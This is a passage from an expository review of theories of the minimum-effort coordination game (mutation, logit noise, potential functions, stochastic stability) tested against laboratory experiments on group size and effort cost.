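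That would not be much of an achievement, for a reason Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) give in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. If selection alone would drive offers to zero and mutation alone would leave them at the midpoint on average, a modeller can get any average in between by adjusting the intensity of selection. In the minimum-effort game at c = 1/4, the same adjustment moves the average from 140 towards 170, passing through 159.

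Akdeniz and van Veelen also suggest looking at variation within and between populations. If selection is weak and mutations are rare, each population is nearly uniform at any given moment, but different populations can be almost anywhere on the effort scale. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, however, efforts varied within each session, and all three low-cost sessions ended above the midpoint while all three high-cost sessions ended below it, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if sessions landed at random. If selection is weak and mutations are frequent, efforts within every population should be spread over the whole range, with a standard deviation of about 17 units. In the experiment it was between 5 and 12, so something was pulling the students' efforts together much more strongly than weak selection would.

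### Where the assumptions matter

Researchers assume weak selection mainly because it makes the long-run frequencies easy to calculate, but the evidence from people is against it. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) had 400 students play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of 16. Each student played against four neighbours and saw what those neighbours earned. Students were more likely to switch to a neighbour's choice the better that neighbour had done, and they responded to payoffs strongly enough that results derived for weak selection might not apply.

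Theory also gives a reason to doubt that such insensitive learners would last. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) model players who compare their current choice with an alternative instead of copying others, and let the players' sensitivity to payoffs evolve. If players start out ignoring payoffs completely, sensitivity at first increases in almost every game. It keeps increasing in coordination games where the better equilibrium is also risk-dominant, as it is here when c is below 1/2. When the worse equilibrium is risk-dominant, the population sometimes splits into very sensitive players and players who choose almost at random. So noisy learning can survive in some games with costly effort, but only in part of the population.

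The case for frequent mutation is stronger. In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, students sometimes had four neighbours who had all made the same choice as they had, so they had nobody different to copy. They still switched 25 to 28 percent of the time. With only two choices, half of all random choices repeat the previous one, so this corresponds to a mutation probability of about one half. In a session of ten people, Nu would be about 5, and Li and colleagues' formula, although derived for large populations, would put the most common efforts at 161 and 119. However, the share of decisions in the experiment that imitation couldn't explain fell by about 4 percent per round, so a single fixed mutation rate is at best a rough description. *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (2008) also argues that people who learn by imitation probably experiment fairly often. It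 shows that with only two strategies the mutation rate doesn't affect which is more common, so a threshold of c = 1/2 between two efforts doesn't depend on that rate.

Where the most common effort settles depends much more on how mutants choose their effort. Li and colleagues let them choose any effort with equal probability, and the limit of 1 − c follows from this. When almost everyone is a mutant, the effort that earns the most is the one that a fraction c of mutants exceed. If mutants tended to choose middling efforts, that effort would be closer to the midpoint. If they changed their parents' effort only slightly, as in Iyer and colleagues' simulations, there would be no reason to expect 1 − c.

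Random mutation also pulls the population towards the middle of the scale. When most players are near 170, a mutant who picks any effort with equal probability will usually choose less, and when most are near 110, a mutant will usually choose more. Akdeniz and van Veelen found that this bias accounted for much of the generosity in two evolutionary models of the ultimatum game. When they let mutants differ only slightly from their parents, offers dropped considerably. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) likewise found less cooperation in two other games when they replaced uniform mutation with reasonable alternatives.

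Li and colleagues' results are also for two players, so they don't explain the effect of group size. They can be roughly extended to larger groups when there are two efforts, mutations are rare and selection is weak. In random groups of n, the payoff advantage of high effort over low is proportional to xⁿ⁻¹ − c, where x is the share choosing high effort. For one effort to replace the other, x has to pass through all the values between 0 and 1, and under weak selection each stage counts about equally. The average of xⁿ⁻¹ over that range is 1/n, so high effort is more common in the long run if c is below 1/n. This calculation, which again is not taken from a published study, gives the same threshold as small errors do. The result may not hold under stronger selection. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that in games with two strategies and more than two players, the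 ranking of the strategies can change as selection strengthens, and can depend on how players imitate one another.

Both teams claim agreement with experiments, but they show only that their predictions move in the right direction, with higher effort when effort costs less. The replicator dynamics without errors also predict this when efforts start out evenly spread. Errors and mutations add a way for a population to leave a common effort level it has already reached, a claim that is harder to test in ten or twenty rounds.

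Mutation is also an odd substitute for human error. People are presumably more careful when a mistake would lose them more, but the mutation rate doesn't depend on the size of the loss. When everyone else chooses 110, a jump to 170 loses nine times as much at c = 0.9 as at c = 0.1, yet a mutant is equally likely to make it in either case.

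## Noisy choice and the potential function

In a model by the economists Simon Anderson, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, players may choose any effort but more often choose efforts with higher payoffs. Unlike random mutations, mistakes therefore become rarer the more they reduce a player's payoff. The model uses the game's potential function, which, before noise is added, ranks the outcomes where all players choose the same effort.

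### A function that counts output once

The potential function of the minimum-effort game is

V = min(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ) − c × (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

The potential function V equals any player's payoff minus the other players' effort costs. When a player changes effort, the others' costs stay the same, so V changes by the same amount as that player's payoff.

V can reach its maximum only where all efforts are equal, because anyone above the minimum could save money without reducing output. If everyone chooses e, then

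V = (1 − nc) × e

When all players choose the same effort e, the potential rises with e if nc is below 1, so the highest common effort maximises it. If nc is above 1, the potential falls with e and the lowest common effort maximises it. For two players the threshold is c = 1/2, the same as for risk dominance. For larger groups it is c = 1/n, where the 1/n − c gradient produced by small errors changes sign.

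The group's total earnings are n times the minimum effort, minus the players' total effort costs, so they are greatest at the highest effort whenever c is below 1. The potential includes the minimum only once because a player who raises it gains only one share of the benefit. When c is between 1/n and 1, the potential is therefore greatest at the lowest effort, which is the worst equilibrium for the group.

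If two players can each choose 110 or 170 cents' worth of effort and c = 1/4, V is 55 when both choose 110, 85 when both choose 170, and 40 when their choices differ. To move from low effort to high, one player must first lose 15 cents by raising effort, after which the other gains 45 by following. To move back, one player must first lose 45 cents. At c = 3/4, the first player to raise effort loses 45 cents, and the first to lower it loses 15. Without some source of error, players would stay at whichever equilibrium they were in.

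In a footnote on van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, Goeree and Holt note that its parameters were extreme. The value of nc was about 7 in the large groups and 0 in the costless rounds. They suggest that these extreme values may explain why effort shifted so much between those two treatments. In the pairs, nc was exactly 1, where every common effort level has the same potential, and they note that choices varied a lot among pairs with changing partners. At c = 1/2, adding a third player to a pair raises nc from 1 to 1.5, but at c = 1/10 a group would need more than ten members for nc to exceed 1.

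### Adding noise

Maximising the potential still predicts too much, since it puts everybody at one end of the scale. Real choices are scattered. Under a logit choice rule, the probability density of choosing effort e is

f(e) proportional to exp(expected payoff of e / μ)

where μ is the error parameter, in the same units as the payoffs. If μ is 7.4 cents, an effort that pays 5 cents more than another is about twice as likely. As μ approaches zero, players almost always choose the best reply, and when μ is very large, they choose almost at random.

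Each player's expected payoffs depend on the choices of the others, which are also noisy. In a logit equilibrium, players respond to the same distribution of choices that their responses produce. Logit equilibrium is a special case of quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Quantal response equilibrium smooths the sharp best replies of standard theory but still requires players' beliefs to match actual choices (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey 2018, *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*).

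Let F(e) be the share of choices below e. One more unit of effort raises the minimum with probability 1 − F(e) in a pair and (1 − F(e))ⁿ⁻¹ in a group of n, so the logit equilibrium satisfies

- for two players: μ f′(e) = f(e) × (1 − F(e) − c)
- for n players: μ f′(e) = f(e) × ((1 − F(e))ⁿ⁻¹ − c)

where f′ is the slope of the density. Choices become more common as effort rises for as long as an extra unit pays for itself on average, and less common after that.

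Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, prove that this equilibrium is unique for every level of noise, even though the game without noise has a continuum of equilibria. One can see why by adding up the n-player condition from the bottom of the range, which gives the density at the point where a share F of choices lies below:

f = f₀ + [(1 − (1 − F)ⁿ)/n − cF] / μ

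Here f₀ is the density at the lowest effort. A larger f₀ raises the density at every value of F, so F reaches 1 at a lower effort. Only one value of f₀ makes F reach 1 exactly at the highest effort allowed.

Setting F = 1 shows that the density at the highest effort exceeds the density at the lowest by (1/n − c)/μ. The highest effort is therefore more common than the lowest if nc is below 1 and less common if nc is above 1, at any level of noise. As μ shrinks, this difference grows without limit and choices concentrate at one end of the effort range.

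A higher cost makes each extra unit of effort less worthwhile, and so does a larger group, because it is less likely that all the others will choose more. Players then tend to choose lower effort, which reduces the expected payoff from high effort further. The model therefore produces both effects that the set of equilibria cannot explain.

Private information about payoffs in Asheim and Yoo's model has no such effect, because making no effort is still best for every type of player if nobody else makes any. In the logit model, there are always some people who choose higher efforts and some who choose lower ones, and this disturbs any common effort level.

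The uniqueness result depends on effort being continuous. Yi (1999), in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games*, notes that with a finite number of effort levels and little enough noise, there is a logit equilibrium close to every strict equilibrium. In the dollar game, a one-step mistake costs 10 cents. If μ is far below that, people hardly ever make such a mistake, so a group choosing 4 has no reason to change its effort.

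### How players could get there

Nobody in an experiment solves these equations. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004), in *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, show that players can reach the same distribution by a much simpler route. Each player drifts towards higher expected payoff, faster where the payoff slope is steeper, while random shocks push their effort up or down:

change in effort = slope of expected payoff × dt + σ × random shock

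The shocks represent miscalculation, curiosity, boredom and anything else that changes a choice for reasons other than expected payoff. Drift affects choices more than noise does where the slope is steep, and less where it is shallow.

The distribution of efforts then follows the Fokker–Planck equation, which physicists use for particles that drift under some force while molecules jostle them:

∂F/∂t = −(slope of expected payoff) × f + μ f′, with μ = σ²/2

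The first term moves choices towards higher payoffs, and the second spreads them out. The distribution stops changing when the two terms cancel, which is the logit condition.

To prove that players get there, Anderson and colleagues find a quantity that can never fall along the way. They call it the stochastic potential:

stochastic potential = expected value of V + μ × (sum of the players' entropies)

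The entropy of a player's choices, −∫ f ln f, measures their disorder and is greatest when all efforts are equally likely. The stochastic potential rises until the distribution reaches a logit equilibrium. The minimum-effort game has only one such equilibrium, so play converges to it from any starting point.

This dynamic fits the paths in Goeree and Holt's sessions. If choices start evenly spread, the average slope for a pair is 1/2 − c, which is +1/4 at the low cost and −1/4 at the high cost. Average effort should therefore rise from the midpoint at the low cost and fall from it at the same speed at the high cost, which is roughly what happened.

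Players in this model respond to the whole population's choices, which makes sense when partners keep changing. Anderson and colleagues mention a version in which players respond to the current choices of fixed opponents, but they do not solve it. It has a simple solution, in which the probability of any combination of efforts is proportional to exp(V/μ). For a pair at c = 1/2, V is minus half the gap between the two efforts. Partners should then stay close together but be as likely to settle near 2 as near 6. Van Huyck and colleagues' fixed pairs did end up choosing the same effort, but it was nearly always 7, and this kind of noise does not explain why they settled so high.

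### One number for two costs

Goeree and Holt estimated μ from the last three rounds of their six ten-round sessions with pairs. They divided the range from 110 to 170 into one-cent steps, calculated the equilibrium probability of each step, and found the μ that made the students' choices most likely. Their estimate was 7.4 cents, with a standard error of 0.5. The calculation treats all 180 choices as independent, but the students in a session influenced each other, so the true uncertainty must be larger.

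At this noise level, the model predicts average efforts of 154 at c = 1/4 and 126 at c = 3/4. The observed averages were 159 and 126. It is less impressive than it looks, because the same choices went into the estimate. Solving the two-player condition for other noise levels shows how much freedom the error parameter gives:

| Error parameter μ (cents) | Predicted average, c = 1/4 | Predicted average, c = 3/4 |
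|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 170 | 110 |
| 2 | 166 | 114 |
| 5 | 159 | 121 |
| 7.4 | 154 | 126 |
| 20 | 145 | 135 |
| Very large | 140 | 140 |

With a suitable μ, the model can match any single average on the correct side of the midpoint. Akdeniz and van Veelen raised the same objection to adjusting the intensity of selection. Here, though, one value of μ has to fit two averages, and the model predicts that they are equally far from 140. The observed averages are 19 and 14 units away, so no single μ fits both exactly, though 7.4 comes fairly close.

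A stricter test is to apply the estimate to different games. Goeree and Holt used the estimate of 7.4 to predict the final efforts in their three-person sessions, which were not used to produce it.

| Three-person game | Cost c | Predicted average | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum effort | 1/10 | 154 | Stuck at the upper limit of 170 |
| Minimum effort | 1/2 | 129 | Close to the prediction |
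| Median effort | 0.1 | 150 | 157 |
| Median effort | 0.4 | 140 | 136 and 138 |
| Median effort | 0.6 | 130 | 113 |

The model gets the order of the costs right in both games, and two of its five predictions are good. In the other three cases, students ended nearer to the limits than the model predicts, as one would expect if their choices were less noisy than the estimate implies.

In the median game at c = 0.4, the model predicts the average correctly but not the distribution of choices. Goeree and Holt say that noise should produce two clusters near the ends of the range, and that the data support this, since about two thirds of the final choices were within 10 units of an end. But solving their condition at μ = 7.4 gives only about a third of choices that close to an end, no more than random choice would.

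### The same noise in the large groups

Van Huyck and colleagues also paid in cents, so one can try the estimate on their experiment. The figures below are new calculations for groups of 15 using the discrete logit formula.

At c = 1/2, somebody in such a group is almost certain to choose 1, so each step up wastes 10 cents. Each number should then be 26 percent as common as the number below it, since exp(−10/7.4) is about 0.26, and 74 percent of players should choose 1. In the tenth round, 72 percent did. The prediction was close even though the estimate of 7.4 came from pairs in another university's laboratory who chose on a different scale.

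The model's predictions for the costless rounds are badly wrong, though. With c = 0 and the same noise, it predicts that only about 18 percent of players will choose 7 and nearly as many will choose 3, but 96 percent of the students were choosing 7 by the fifth costless round. In the model, fourteen noisy players will probably include one who chooses 2 or 3, so going from 4 to 7 hardly affects a player's expected earnings. The students seem to have noticed instead that choosing 7 could not cost them anything. Under logit choice, that kind of reason has no effect unless the expected gain is large.

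Less noise would improve the model's fit when effort is free but worsen it when effort is costly. With μ at about 3.5 cents, the model predicts that 96 percent of players choose 7 when effort is free and 94 percent choose 1 when it is costly. Yi describes the model's predictions for this experiment as surprisingly accurate, but those are the predictions as noise vanishes, which are 1 in the large groups, 7 in the costless rounds and 4 in pairs. They match the most common choices in the first two cases but don't cover the spread of the other choices.

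For pairs with changing partners, Yi reports a median choice of 5, not far from the equilibrium prediction of 4. The equilibrium ignores whether partners will meet again, so it also predicts 4 for lasting pairs, and that prediction is far off.

### Sessions that went their own way

A model with one equilibrium for each cost and group size predicts that sessions with the same settings will end with similar average choices. Goeree and Holt note that, at each cost, two of the three session averages for pairs were within one standard deviation of the prediction. But that standard deviation, 12 units, is the predicted spread of individual choices. If each student counts as one independent draw, the average of ten students should have a standard deviation of about 4. The sessions that ended at 166 and 112 missed their predictions by 12 and 14.

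Those two sessions also had the least spread, with a standard deviation of only 5. The pooled standard deviations of 11 and 14 include differences between sessions, so their closeness to the predicted 12 overstates how well the model describes any one session. Goeree and Holt acknowledge that this kind of equilibrium model cannot capture the effect of a session's early history.

The three-person session at c = 1/10 is even harder to reconcile with the model. At μ = 7.4, only about 3 percent of choices should fall within a cent of the upper limit, but once the students reached that limit, none of them moved away from it. Goeree and Holt call this lock-in, and they think the median session with the lowest effort cost might also have locked in with more rounds.

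Crawford had already objected to an early version of the model on these grounds. He agreed that it captured some of the effects of cost and group size, but thought it did so by the wrong mechanism. The noise in a logit equilibrium never goes away, but in his estimates from van Huyck and colleagues' experiments, the random part of players' choices starts out large and declines steadily to zero as they learn to predict one another. Play can then settle permanently on an equilibrium far from the logit one.

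The evidence on whether noise disappears with experience is mixed. Anderson and colleagues argue for keeping it in the model because estimates from laboratory data are significantly above zero, and Goeree and Holt's twenty-round sessions levelled off without approaching the limits. But the estimate of 7.4 comes from rounds 8 to 10, which is early if noise is still falling. In van Huyck and colleagues' large groups, the share choosing 1 rose from 72 percent at the end of the first ten rounds to 84 percent at the end of the later rounds played at the same cost. In the logit model, that corresponds to a fall in μ from about 7.9 cents to 5.5. The noise was still substantial after twenty rounds, but it was shrinking, which is more consistent with Crawford's account than with a fixed error parameter.

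### When the penalty is curved

The logit model's predictions can depend more on the shape of the payoffs than its early successes suggest. Yi extends the model to games where players lose the square of their distance from the group's minimum or median, as in van Huyck and colleagues' median experiment. In these games, if effort is continuous and higher efforts benefit the group, the logit equilibrium approaches the highest effort as noise vanishes, regardless of group size.

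Under such a penalty, choosing an effort slightly above the median reduces a player's payoff very little, because the square of a small number is tiny. The expected gain from possibly raising the median is proportional to the extra effort, so players benefit from raising their effort in small steps. Yet the groups in that experiment stayed at their first median.

Yi attributes the conflict with the model to the seven-point scale, on which players cannot change their effort in small steps. In a group of nine, moving one step above the old median is worthwhile only if each of the others has a more than 39 percent chance of doing the same. With 101 efforts over the same range, the threshold is 17 percent. In van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin's later experiment, which had 101 efforts, 18 of 36 groups reached the most efficient outcome. But the outcomes of another 16 still depended strongly on where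 the groups had started, so a finer scale removes only part of the conflict.

### Different costs and private information

A potential function also exists when two players have different costs per unit of effort. It equals the minimum effort minus both players' total effort costs, so it favours high effort when the two unit costs add up to less than 1. A player with a low cost can therefore offset a partner with a high one. In Li's experiment, the potential favours high effort when one player's cost is 0.15 and the other's is 0.65, but not when both costs are 0.65.

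Li used the potential and stochastic potential to predict what happens when players do not know their partner's cost. For given costs, not knowing should reduce effort at first but make little difference once play has settled. The experimental results are consistent with the second prediction, but they are a weak test of the logit equilibrium because players kept the same partners.

### Regret as a rival explanation

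The logit rule depends only on expected payoffs. In Kovach and Tserenjigmid's focal quantal response equilibrium, players act as if the payoffs of options that stand out, which they call focal, were δ higher than they are. The equilibrium is otherwise defined as before. With logit choice, this multiplies the odds of choosing a focal option over a non-focal one by exp(δ/μ).

They derive the focal options from regret, so that the theory can't be adjusted to fit every possible result. When efforts range from 110 to 170, the maximum regret from choosing effort e is the larger of c(e − 110), the regret if the partner chose 110, and (1 − c)(170 − e), the regret if the partner chose 170. An effort is focal if its maximum regret is no higher than the average maximum regret over all efforts. The focal efforts run from 110 to 140 at c = 0.9, and from 140 to 170 at c = 0.1.

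That agrees with the direction of Goeree and Holt's one-shot results, but it only picks out half of the range, so it doesn't explain why about half the students chose exactly 110 at the high cost. Kovach and Tserenjigmid don't estimate the bonus for this game. Their quantitative evidence comes from other games, such as two lopsided versions of matching pennies. Students chose one option 96 percent of the time in one version and 8 percent in the other. A plain logit model with the same noise in both versions predicts 79 and 35 percent, while a model with the bonus predicts 95 and 8 percent.

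Results from the repeated minimum-effort game fit the regret theory less well. By the same formula, the focal efforts are those above about 137 at c = 1/4 and those below about 143 at c = 3/4, so the two sets barely overlap. The bonus should affect people's first choices, but first choices at the two costs were indistinguishable.

Group size doesn't change the focal efforts. The minimum of the others' efforts can lie anywhere on the scale however many players there are, so the largest possible regrets stay the same. In the dollar game, the focal numbers are 3, 4 and 5 for both a pair and a group of 15. In the first round of the large groups, 31 percent of the students chose 7, which is too regrettable to be focal under the theory. Kovach and Tserenjigmid themselves suggest that options leading to the best outcome for everyone might also attract players. That seems a better guess about first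 choices in this game, but it doesn't explain why large groups then abandon them.

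## Rare mistakes and the very long run

In a logit equilibrium, players keep making mistakes at the same rate. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young in *The Evolution of Conventions*, asked what happens as mistakes become rarer. Players in these models nearly always choose a best reply to what others have done recently, but occasionally somebody errs or experiments. These mistakes move the population from one common effort level to another, so it eventually reaches every level, wherever it began. As the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero, the population usually spends nearly all its time at a single level, called the stochastically stable outcome.

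### Counting mistakes

Finding that outcome means counting how many players must err at once to move the population from one common effort to another. If each player errs with a small probability ε, the chance that m players all err in the same round is roughly proportional to ε to the power m. With ε at one in a thousand, a move that takes two mistakes happens roughly a thousand times as often as one that takes three. For very small ε, only the number of mistakes matters, and the population spends almost all its time at the outcome that takes the most mistakes to leave and the fewest to reach.

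When players are matched in random pairs and choose between two efforts, high effort is the better reply if more than a share c of the others choose it. In a population of N, about cN players must therefore switch by mistake before the rest want to move from low effort to high, and about (1 − c)N before they want to move from high to low. With 100 players and c = 1/4, that is 25 mistakes to move up and 75 to move down. High effort is stochastically stable when c is below 1/2 and low effort when c is above it, so the stable effort is also the risk-dominant one. The number of mistakes needed doesn't depend on the size of the step between efforts, so with seven efforts the stable one is 7 when c is below 1/2 and 1 when c is above it. At c = 1/2 all seven are stochastically stable.

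Efforts moved in these directions in the experiments with changing partners. But small errors, the potential function and the replicator dynamics from an even start all give the same threshold for pairs, so those experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

### When one mistake is enough

When the whole group plays together, lowering effort takes fewer mistakes than raising it. If everyone is at 7 and one player slips to 3, the others' best reply is 3. To get back to 7, all n players must err upwards in the same round, or n − 1 of them if the last player happens to revise before the others lower their effort again. Riechmann (2005), in *Dynamic Behavior in Minimum Effort Coordination Games*, assumes that everybody responds to the last announced minimum, so that all n must err, and proves that the lowest effort is stochastically stable for any group size.

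The cost of effort doesn't affect the number of mistakes needed, so the prediction is effort 1 at both c = 0.01 and c = 0.99. This fits poorly with Myung and Romero's lasting groups of four, whose average effort was still 4.9 at a cost of 0.05. For lasting pairs, the prediction depends on when players revise their choices. If they revise one at a time, a single mistake can move a pair either up or down, and no effort level has an advantage. Under Riechmann's rule, pairs should end at effort 1, but most real pairs went to 7.

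Riechmann saw that a theory with one answer for pairs and for groups of 16 leaves out something important, so he also worked out how long each common effort would last. He supposed that each player errs in one round out of ten and then picks any of the seven numbers with equal probability. These are the expected numbers of rounds before the group moves:

| Everyone starts at | 2 players | 7 players | 16 players |
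|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 11 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 33 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 100 or more | Practically forever | Practically forever |

Riechmann suggests that players might settle for the highest effort that seems safe enough, for instance one that would last six rounds. In the table, that effort is 7 in pairs, 2 in groups of seven and 1 in groups of 16. (He says the rule gives 1 in all the larger groups, but his own figures give 2 for groups of seven.) In the experiments he collected, the average minimum near the end was 6.07 in pairs, 2.17 in groups of seven and 1.00 in groups of 16. The fit is good, but he chose six rounds knowing the results, and the rule gives the same answer whatever the cost of effort.

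### Minimum, median and average

Robles (1997), in *Evolution and Long Run Equilibria in Coordination Games*, extended the method of Kandori, Mailath and Rob to games that a whole population plays together, with payoffs that depend on some summary of everyone's choices. For the games of van Huyck and colleagues, Crawford reports that when mistakes are rare, the population almost always plays the lowest effort in the long run if payoffs depend on any choice ranked below the median, and the highest if they depend on one ranked above it. If payoffs depend on the median itself, the population spends a positive share of its time at each common effort level.

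In a group of nine, five players must err in the same direction to move the median, so it is as easy to raise as to lower. The second-lowest choice falls if two players err downwards but rises only if eight err upwards.

This puts the large minimum groups and the median groups on the correct sides. But the theory fits the median groups only loosely, because it predicts that such a group will move among all seven efforts in the long run, while the actual groups stayed at their first median. The theory also makes the same prediction whether the game depends on the lowest or the second-lowest of 15 choices, although one careless player can spoil coordination only when the lowest counts. Crawford objects that the theory discards much of what could be learned from the experiments about such differences.

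When payoffs depend on the average effort, the long-run outcome depends on how players round that average. Robles found that the stable efforts lie away from both ends of the scale. Hansen and Kaarbøe (1998), in *Equilibrium Selection and the Rate of Convergence in Coordination Games*, traced this to his assumption that players round the average to the nearest available effort. In their example, with nine players and five efforts, this rule makes 3 the only stable effort. If players instead round up as soon as the average is four-ninths of the way to the next effort, 4 becomes stable too. With a suitable rounding rule, any effort shared by all players can be stable. The minimum-effort game needs no rounding rule, because the minimum of several whole numbers is always a whole number.

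### Two cost thresholds for random groups

When players meet in random groups of n and choose between two efforts, high effort is the better reply if its share of the population exceeds c^(1/(n − 1)). Low effort is easier to leave than high effort when that share is below one half. So high effort is stochastically stable when

c < (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹

This is a new, unpublished calculation for large populations. It agrees with the potential function's threshold of 1/n only for groups of two.

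| Players per group | Mistake counting, (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ | Potential function, 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 15 | about 0.00006 | about 0.067 |

In groups of 15, high effort can win under mistake counting only if effort costs almost nothing. High effort is rewarded only when all 14 other members choose it too, so even when c is 0.00006, about half the population must be choosing high effort for it to be worthwhile.

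The published sessions with re-matched groups of three don't show which threshold is right, because Goeree and Holt used costs of 1/10 and 1/2, and both thresholds lie between those. A session at c = 0.3 would fall between the two thresholds, but the gap is narrow. Re-matched groups of five at c = 1/10 would make a better test. The threshold there is 0.06 if we count mistakes and 0.2 if we use the potential function, so effort should end low if the first method is right and high if the second is.

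### How long the long run is

Suppose a population is stuck at low effort, c = 1/4, and players meet in random pairs and all choose again each round. High effort is stochastically stable, so eventually enough players will err at once for the rest to switch to high effort. The average waits below are new calculations from the binomial distribution, based on the assumption that an error always means choosing the other effort level.

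| Players | Mistakes needed | Wait if 10% of choices are errors | Wait if 1% are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 14 rounds | 8,800 rounds |
| 20 | 5 | 23 rounds | 730,000 rounds |
| 100 | 25 | 77,000 rounds | about 10²⁷ rounds |

A laboratory session lasts ten or twenty rounds. Ten players who make mistakes 10 percent of the time might just switch equilibria within a session, but the theory relies on the limit in which the mistake rate approaches zero, and 10 percent is far from that. At a rate of 1 percent, the theory can't predict play within a session, and with 100 players it can't predict play over any period that people could observe.

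However, Goeree and Holt's students had not settled on a common effort, and their efforts under the two costs diverged much too soon for rare mistakes to be the reason.

Whole-group play is different because a single error is enough to move the group. If 1 percent of choices were errors, fifteen players at 7 would stay there for only about 8 rounds on average, under Riechmann's assumption about what people choose when they err. Hansen and Kaarbøe prove something similar for games that depend on the average. When players' best replies lean strongly enough in one direction, the wait depends on how often a single player errs, and it stays short however large the population becomes. So in large groups, where the long-run prediction has been most accurate, it could come true within an afternoon.

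### Mistakes that die out

Crawford accepts that these predictions match the broad pattern of the experiments. As with the logit model, he objects to the assumption that people keep making mistakes at a constant rate. That assumption makes sense if newcomers keep arriving or something new keeps happening, but a closed group of students learns how its members behave, and its mistakes die out. Where the group settles depends on what happened earlier, and stochastic stability removes this dependence on history. Crawford adds that no amount of real data can refute a prediction about the long run.

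How much this matters depends on how quickly mistakes fade. Crawford cites a 1995 result by Robles for random pairs. If mistakes die out slowly enough, the population still ends up at the stochastically stable outcome. Otherwise, it gets stuck somewhere along the way.

How slowly the error rate must fall depends on how many mistakes must happen at once. Suppose a player's chance of erring in round t is 1/t. The expected number of that player's errors is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit. The expected number of rounds in which two given players err together is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which stays below 1.65. Individual errors therefore continue forever, while joint errors eventually stop. A large group playing as a whole would still fall to the lowest effort, but a population of 100 in random pairs would need 25 people to err at once, which would almost certainly never happen.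 Crawford's objection is thus much more damaging for random pairs than for large groups.

### Neighbours, and mistakes that hurt

The wait can be shorter if people deal mostly with their neighbours. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* (Raducha and San Miguel, 2022) reviews models of a "circular city", where players stand in a ring and interact only with their nearest neighbours. If each player has two neighbours and c is below 1/2, one neighbour at high effort is enough to make high effort worthwhile. If two adjacent players switch to high effort by mistake at the same time, each then has reason to stay there, and their neighbours join them one by one until everyone in the ring chooses high effort. Two mistakes are enough whether the ring has 100 people or a million. Players still end up at the risk-dominant effort, but sooner. These models may well describe a town or an industry,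 but they don't help with experiments that draw partners from the whole room.

Another reply is to make mistakes rarer the more payoff they lose, as logit choice does. Staudigl (2012), in *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, sets out the usual alternatives by giving each mistake a weight. Mistakes with a higher weight become rare more quickly as noise vanishes. Plain counting gives every mistake a weight of 1. Under logit choice, the weight is the payoff that the player gives up, and under probit choice, which assumes normally distributed errors, it is half the square of that payoff. The population then settles at the outcome that takes the greatest total weight of mistakes to leave.

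Under the logit rule, which makes mistakes less likely the more payoff they lose, the cost of effort matters again in whole-group play. When players revise one at a time, raising the group's effort by one unit requires n − 1 of them to lose c each before the last one gains by following, for a total loss of (n − 1)c. Lowering it by one unit requires one player to lose 1 − c, after which the others follow without loss. The two losses are equal at c = 1/n, the potential function's threshold.

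Random groups whose members revise one at a time have the same threshold if mistakes follow the logit rule. A similar calculation for the probit rule gives a threshold of about 0.37 for groups of three and 0.16 for groups of 15. The threshold for groups of three is therefore 0.25, 0.33 or 0.37 depending on how people err, and for groups of 15 the largest figure is more than two thousand times the smallest. Staudigl concludes from two decades of this research that it will not yield a robust theory of which equilibrium people reach. Crawford cites an even stronger result by James Bergin and Barton Lipman, who showed that if mistake rates may differ between situations, a suitable choice of rates can make any strict equilibrium the one selected in the long run. Letting mistakes depend on the payoff they lose brings the theory closer to the data, but researchers must first measure the mistakes.

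### Risk-takers and simple reasoners

The players in these models care only about average payoffs. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, let players like or dislike risk. They find that strong enough risk-seeking selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while strong enough risk aversion selects the equilibrium with the best worst-case payoff. Both results hold for plain and logit mistakes.

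Under their formula, high effort wins in the minimum-effort game with random pairs and plain mistakes if c is below what a player would pay for an even chance of gaining one unit. A risk-neutral player would pay 0.5, the usual threshold. A risk-lover with a risk parameter of 1 would pay 0.62, and a cautious player with a parameter of −1 would pay 0.38. In *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026), two subgroups with different attitudes to risk can settle on different choices and stay there, each making what it regards as the best reply. That might explain some of the scatter that remained in Goeree and Holt's last rounds, though nobody measured those students' attitudes to risk.

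Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, argue that people cooperate because they are less than fully rational. Each player in their model imagines trying each action once, against an opponent who cooperates with the probability the player expects, and picks whichever action came out better instead of calculating average payoffs. Two such players end up cooperating from almost any starting beliefs. They then let this rule compete with maximising expected payoffs, and find that the rule is both evolutionarily and stochastically stable.

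The result depends on a change to the stag hunt. People are assumed to care about their reputations and would rather be let down than let someone else down, so hunting hare while the other waits for the stag becomes the worst outcome. In the minimum-effort game, however, a player who chooses low effort gets the same payoff whatever the partner does. A player who imagines each effort once therefore chooses high effort exactly when the imagined partner does. If a share x of the population chooses high effort now, the same share will choose it next time. In random groups of three, the share becomes x² because both imagined partners have to choose high effort, so cooperation shrinks at every effort cost between 0 and 1.

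## Learning from experience and getting stuck

In models of rare mistakes, players keep making errors at the same rate forever. Crawford and Bruno Broseta developed a learning model in which the errors die out, and Crawford reports how it fits van Huyck and colleagues' data. Players begin with different guesses about one another, revise them after each announcement, and gradually come to agree.

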